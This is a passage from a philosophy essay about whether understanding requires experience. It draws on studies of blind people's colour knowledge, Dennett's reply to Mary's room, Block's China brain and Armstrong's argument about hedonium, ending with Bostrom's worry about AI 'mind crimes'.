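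People can also know an object's colour without using it to categorise the object. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables, but the participants didn't use colour when they sorted the same foods into groups. Colour rarely affected ChatGPT's odd-one-out choices either, but the blind participants had touched and eaten the foods, so they could draw on other experiences.

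Sensory experience affects how people represent objects. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* compared the silent gestures that blind and sighted people made for different words. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to gesture for animals and for objects too large to handle, but just as likely to gesture for things they could handle. For "banana", people in both groups might mime peeling one.

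Brain scans also suggest that people can store knowledge of colour in more than one way. In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Wang and colleagues compared how the brains of blind and sighted people represented the colours of familiar objects. A region in the left anterior temporal lobe represented these colours in both groups. Other regions, including ones involved in seeing colour, did so only in sighted people. So sighted people seem to have two forms of colour knowledge, one that comes from seeing and one that doesn't depend on it, while blind people have only the second.

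A blind person can therefore think about red apples, talk about them and predict which ones will match without having seen red. This is strong evidence against the view that people need to experience a feature to understand anything about it. It is much weaker evidence that a machine could understand apples without experiencing anything, because every participant was conscious and had a lifetime of touch, taste and sound. The experiments also can't settle whether Mary learns something, since blind participants could answer every question correctly and still not know what red looks like.

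### Is anything left over?

Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. In *Consciousness Explained*, he supposed that her captors try to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. She notices at once that it is the wrong colour. She already knows exactly how blue and yellow things would affect her nervous system, so she can tell from her own reactions which colour she is seeing. Dennett thought people find this hard to believe because they imagine Mary knowing a great deal about colour rather than everything.

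On the deflationary view, once we know every feature of apples a system represents and how it uses them, no further question remains about whether it understands apples. Someone who still asks may be like the worker who has checked everything about a blue egg and asks whether it is *really* a blegg.

The usual reply is that how we classify an experience doesn't settle whether someone has it. The factory can put a borderline egg in either bin without getting any fact wrong, but if a dentist decided by convention that a patient's toothache didn't count as pain, the patient would know that the dentist had missed something. Block made a similar point with a forerunner of Searle's gym. He imagined the people of China phoning one another in the same pattern as the signals in a brain in pain, and he doubted that the country as a whole would be in pain.

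The philosopher David Cole challenged this intuition by imagining that each of his neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing. The neurons would not believe that together they produced someone who understood English, but they would be wrong. A deflationist could add that the dental patient's protest is also something a brain does. If scientists could explain every step that led to the protest, including why the patient was so sure that the pain was more than a set of functions, it is unclear what else the pain itself would explain.

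The deflationary answer is more convincing about the word "understand" than about experience. Suppose everyone agreed that a robot could do whatever people can do with apples, that its states referred to apples, and that it felt nothing. Any remaining disagreement about whether to call this understanding would probably be about the word. Choosing a different word wouldn't resolve a disagreement about whether the robot felt anything.

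### Would a copy of a happy mind be happy?

Whether a system feels anything also bears on its moral status, meaning whether its interests count for their own sake. Many philosophers think a being's welfare matters only if it can feel pleasure or pain. If features alone could produce feelings, people might create a great deal of happiness or suffering just by running programs.

Some people have imagined filling the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to contain as much happiness as possible, by finding the happiest possible state of mind and copying it. Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, objected that a copy of that mind's symbols might not be happy. He starts with a crude program that keeps a counter called My_happiness at its maximum and repeats "I have ultimate happiness!" If the English words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings, the unchanged program would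 seem to be in endless agony, so its happiness was only a label.

This is the renaming test applied to feelings, and Armstrong thinks a much richer program could pass it. Suppose hedonium includes a happy memory, and someone renames "memory" as "spatula". An outsider who studied the program should still be able to work out that "spatula" means memory. For that, the program would have to store, retrieve and use many memories. A pointer to a memory stored elsewhere wouldn't be enough, because someone could replace what it points to. Similarly, a program that expects to become happier must be capable of surprise. If it runs exactly the same way a trillion times, its expectation comes true every time or never, and Armstrong doubts that this is still an expectation.

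Armstrong also thinks the symbols must correspond to something around the system. If a brain formed by pure chance in empty space and went through the same states as Napoleon's brain during a battle, he says, its thoughts wouldn't be about that battle or anything in its surroundings. He would accept a simulated Napoleon in a virtual world, because its symbols would match things in that world and it could test its predictions there. He concludes that genuine hedonium might need whole agents that learn, explore and interact. Filling the universe with them would be more like creating many happy lives than copying one moment of bliss.

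One commenter objected that Armstrong had answered a question about meaning and assumed the answer also covered experience. The commenter cited the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who thinks a representation becomes conscious when, among other conditions, it is available to the whole system and the system experiences it as happening now, as part of a world. These conditions might require some complexity, but perhaps no more than an animal has. Armstrong replied that either hedonium must be more complex than people expect, or happiness doesn't require an agent comparable to a human.

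Pain in a missing limb is a problem for Armstrong's argument. Someone who has lost a hand can feel pain that seems to be in that hand and hurts just as much as if the hand were there, so a feeling doesn't seem to need a real object where it appears to be. Armstrong could reply that the person still has a brain with a long history of dealing with hands and injuries. His argument is more plausible for happiness that is *about* something, such as joy that a daughter has come home. A copy of that joy with no daughter, no home and no memory of either might not be the same feeling, but that doesn't mean it would feel like nothing.

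The same reasoning applies to suffering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have worried that an AI could commit "mind crimes" by creating minds that suffer when it simulates people in enough detail to predict what they will do. Armstrong suggests that the AI could avoid this if its predictions used words such as "suffering" only as labels, as a sentence in a novel does. The AI would still need to know what suffering is to avoid causing it, but the part that makes the predictions would not. On his view, a simulation of someone in pain should leave out the rich connections that would make hedonium genuinely happy.
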